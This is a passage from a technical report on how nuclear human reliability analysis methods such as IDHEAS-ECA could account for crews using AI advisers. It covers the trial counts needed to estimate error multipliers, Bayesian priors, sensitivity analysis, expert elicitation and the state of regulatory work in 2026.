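An NRC working group ran into similar trouble when it applied IDHEAS-ECA to the operator actions in the agency's own risk models. Chang (2024) reports in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that the group found the instructions unclear on when an analyst may leave out failures of understanding or decision-making. The instructions also often lacked the detail to show whether an attribute applied to a given situation. Some attributes have ten levels, and the analysts couldn't confidently choose among them. The group's experience also raised concerns about double counting.

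Three of the attributes Chang discusses would matter for an AI adviser: a lack of backup or peer checking, staff who don't practise checking their own or each other's work, and missing or ineffective peer checking or supervision. An analyst who expects a crew to accept advice unchecked could reasonably pick any or all of them.

The NRC responded by starting to write a desktop guide with fuller instructions for every attribute and by collecting finished analyses that others can consult. The guide was still in development in October 2024, and Chang gives no figures on whether the new material makes analysts agree more. So far, the clearest benefit of structured guidance is that it makes disagreements easier to trace. Liao and colleagues could usually find the step at which two teams diverged if the teams had documented their reasoning.

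This is a reason to give an AI factor only two or three levels, each with a worked example. Before publishing the factor, developers could have several analysts rate the same set of advisers. That would cost far less than an experiment with crews and would show early whether the definitions work.

### How many trials a multiplier needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a condition raises the error probability from p₁ to p₂. The number of trials they need in each group is roughly:

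n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Error probabilities to tell apart | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.002 | About 23,500 |
| 0.002 and 0.004 | About 11,700 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | About 2,300 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | About 80 |

Every row of the table doubles the error probability, but a doubling takes far more trials to detect when errors are rare, because most trials produce no error. At four exercises a day, comparing probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would occupy a simulator for more than 1,100 days. The multiplier would still be uncertain, because with 23 errors in one group and 46 in the other, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3.

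Researchers can avoid most of this burden by planting wrong advice. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, and crews follow its wrong advice 20% of the time if they can easily check it and 40% if they can't. If researchers wait for mistakes to happen naturally, crews will follow wrong advice in only 0.2% or 0.4% of all trials, and detecting that difference takes about 11,700 trials per group. If researchers count only trials with wrong advice, they are comparing 20% with 40% and need about 80 per group. Crews also have to see plenty of right advice, or they will stop believing the adviser. Even if only one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 800 trials per group would be enough.

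The formula assumes independent trials, but trials with the same crew are not independent. If each crew faces ten planted mistakes and the correlation between its results is 0.2, the number of trials needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 80 to about 220, or 22 crews. The simulator studies described earlier had fourteen, ten and four crews.

### Borrowing strength from other data

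Bayesian updating reduces the burden by starting from what researchers already know, expressed as a probability distribution called a prior, and revising it as results come in. For example, researchers might judge from other fields that crews follow wrong advice about 40% of the time, and give this estimate the weight of ten trials. The 90% range is then about 17% to 66%. If crews follow wrong advice in 12 of 20 new trials, the estimate rises to (4 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 53%, and the range narrows to about 38% to 68%.

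Using the prior has saved about ten trials, but it does so only if the other field resembles a control room. Medical results would make a better prior if they were expressed as the share of right answers that turned into errors rather than as ratios, because the unaided error rate limits how large the ratio can be.

With very few crews, the method mainly shows how uncertain the error probability is. If four crews all succeed and the researchers use a standard prior that contains almost no information, the 90% range for that probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.36, so an analyst could defend nearly any estimate.

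Studies that use simplified simulators can include more participants. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), by two NRC psychologists, describes the agency's Human Performance Test Facility, which has the Rancor simulator that HUNTER's developers also use. Researchers could have hundreds of students use an AI adviser in Rancor to test whether people accept wrong advice less often when advice is easier to check. They could then test a few licensed crews in a full simulator to see whether the effect is similar for professionals.

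That second step is essential. Chang reports that preliminary comparisons show differences too large to neglect between simulator data and other human reliability data, such as maintenance records. Results from students may differ from those of licensed crews by at least as much.

### How sparse data affect IDHEAS-ECA estimates

In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) used Bayesian methods to estimate how much uncertainty a shortage of data adds. Advanced reactors will be more automated, so crews will often work in conditions that few existing studies cover. The researchers found only eight publications from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error for microreactors. Only one used a formal HRA method, and it applied SPAR-H's nominal probabilities without rating any factors.

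Radziszewski and Sakurahara built a small model with the same structure as IDHEAS-ECA, in which two base factors set a probability and two weights adjust it. They fitted it to 21 invented records of errors and trials, with the fewest records for the worst conditions, as in the NRC's real data. In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the estimated error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. They consider this spread comparable to the uncertainty in other inputs to a risk model, but add that the ratio can reach 5 to 10 when a factor level has fewer than three records.

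The most relevant case for a new AI factor is the one in which a weight had no records. It had the widest uncertainty of the three, but the ratio still didn't exceed 3.6, partly because the researchers assumed that every weight lies between 1 and 5. Without data, a weight keeps the range they gave it, and the 95th percentile of an even spread from 1 to 5 is four times the 5th. If they had allowed weights up to 20, it would have been almost ten times the 5th. IDHEAS-ECA already has a weight of 10 for one kind of failure under transparency, so an upper limit of 5 may be too low for an AI factor. The lower limit of 1 also rules out the possibility that an adviser makes errors less likely.

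The calculation also assumes that the analyst picks the right level for every factor. The five teams' results in the 2016 test differed 10- to 1,000-fold, which suggests that disagreement between analysts could outweigh the uncertainty from sparse data. This comparison is rough because the methods and tasks were different. Radziszewski and Sakurahara are now applying their approach to the full method and the real data. The approach may be most useful for choosing experiments, because it identifies which weight contributes most to the uncertainty.

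### When the adviser or the crew changes

A multiplier measured with one version of an AI adviser may be wrong for the next, because an update may change how often the adviser is wrong, which faults it gets wrong and how it explains its advice. A pump's failure rate, by contrast, stays relevant while the plant keeps using the same kind of pump.

Engineers can easily retest the adviser's accuracy. If a new version diagnoses 300 simulated faults of one type without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate for faults like these is below 1%. Retesting the crews is much harder. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in how often they follow wrong advice takes about 90 planted mistakes with each version, and a supplier might release the next version before the plant had finished. The new version may also make fewer but more convincing mistakes, so good accuracy results don't show that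 crews still follow wrong advice at the old rate.

Results are more likely to hold after an adviser is updated if the factor describes something the update doesn't change. Bye suggests confining a machine-learning controller to limited inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for its intended use. If a plant similarly required every version of its adviser to name two independent readings in a fixed format, a result about how well crews use those readings might apply to later versions, while a result about how much crews trust version 3 probably wouldn't. This favours verifiability over trust calibration as a factor.

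Freezing the software solves only part of the problem, because crews may still come to rely on it more. Suppose a plant has ten crews and tests each one once a year with a deliberate mistake in the adviser's advice. To detect a rise from 30% to 60% in how often crews accept these mistakes, the plant would need about 40 results from before the change and 40 from after it, or four years of exercises for each set. Plants with the same adviser could get an answer sooner by pooling their results.

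Real events could add to this record. Skogstad and colleagues point out that AI is much easier to include in a retrospective analysis, because the analyst already knows how the system behaved. Event reports would need to include the software version, the AI's recommendation and whether the crew followed it.

### Working without a measured value

Until such data exist, an analyst could ask experts for a value. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) summarises the NRC's procedure. A sponsor defines the question and forms a panel. The experts receive the same data and some training, then challenge each other's judgements before combining them. Coles and colleagues tried a small version with six experts in a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, but they asked about ways to estimate response times rather than for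 numerical values.

The procedure is affordable, but its stated purpose is to represent what a technical community already knows, "not to create new knowledge". That community has very little experience of crews using AI advisers in emergencies. The experts might also agree mainly because they have read the same few experiments. Their judgement would be a reasonable prior for Bayesian updating but a weak basis for a permanent multiplier.

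Another option is to keep a rough value and give it a wide uncertainty range. This is more honest, but it raises the mean error probability. Analysts often describe error probabilities with a lognormal distribution, whose long upper tail pulls the mean above the median. With a median of 0.01, the mean is about 0.0125 if the 95th percentile is three times the median, and about 0.027 if it is ten times. A risk model that uses the mean would therefore assign a higher error probability when an adviser is new, however good the adviser is.

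Sensitivity analysis avoids choosing a value at first and looks for the point at which the decision would change. Suppose a crew without an adviser fails 2% of the time. With an adviser that is wrong in 2% of cases, the crew fails 1% of the time after right advice and in a share, a, of cases after wrong advice. The adviser breaks even when:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × a = 0.02

This gives a = 0.51. The analyst only has to find out whether crews fail more than about half the time when the advice is wrong, or less. The medical experiments don't settle this, since wrong advice turned between 14% and 71% of right answers into errors. But if crews' true failure rate is 30%, just over 40 independent trials with wrong advice would probably be enough to show that it is below 51%.

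It makes sense to do this calculation before the other two, because it shows whether the missing number matters and how precisely anyone needs to know it. In this example, a plant could decide whether to install the adviser without a multiplier. A PRA still needs a number for the event, and the best available stopgap is an expert prior with a wide range.

Analysts have little official help with this. IDHEAS-ECA requires sensitivity analysis, but Chang acknowledges that the method lacks numerical guidance on the uncertainty of its error probabilities. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) report in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* that participants in an international workshop wanted consistent ways to treat uncertainty and use it in decisions.

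### The official position in late 2026

No official HRA method appears to have adopted an AI-specific factor by December 2026. The NRC is working on closely related subjects, but mainly to decide how its staff should review new designs rather than how analysts should calculate error probabilities. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include titles on remote operation, autonomous operation and function allocation (dividing work between people and machines), but none on HRA factors for AI.

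Morrow and Hughes Green describe similar priorities. They want operators' trust in automation to be well calibrated, but they don't propose a way to rate it. They also explain that applicants for a reactor licence test whether operators can perform well in realistic normal and abnormal scenarios. If some of those scenarios included wrong advice, HRA analysts could get data from tests that applicants already run.

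The NRC's design guidance also has gaps. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of how well the guidance covers adaptive automation, which does more or less of the work as conditions change. The evaluation found the guidance good enough for reviewing monitoring and failure detection, but not for reviewing what triggers a change or how the operator's role shifts. A report prepared for the NRC, *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, leaves it to possible later reports to assess whether existing guidance is adequate.

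Researchers at the institutions closest to the NRC still disagree. Bye, who manages the Halden research programme in Norway, thinks existing methods can still work, while Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, and his co-authors would ideally have new factors. EPRI and its consultants compared their approach with IDHEAS-ECA in a paper listed in ANS's *19th International Conference on Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Analysis (PSA 2025)* (2025), but EPRI doesn't appear to have published an AI factor.

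Outside the United States, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) may be closest to producing a new official list. SSM's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), the first of two reports, gathers information on operators' likely tasks and what may affect their performance. It warns that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that these reactors will need fewer operators. Dang and colleagues report a similar concern raised at a 2022 symposium, that current HRA methods may need reassessment for digital or remote control rooms. A project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has recommended forming a group to develop technical guidance on AI, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

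*Extending Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Explicit Inclusion of Organizational Factors* (Tabibzadeh, Mosleh and Jafary, 2025), prepared for the NRC, is a precedent for extending the lists. CREAM has had a factor for the adequacy of the organisation since 1998, so even an influence that specialists have long recognised can take decades to be added to other methods.
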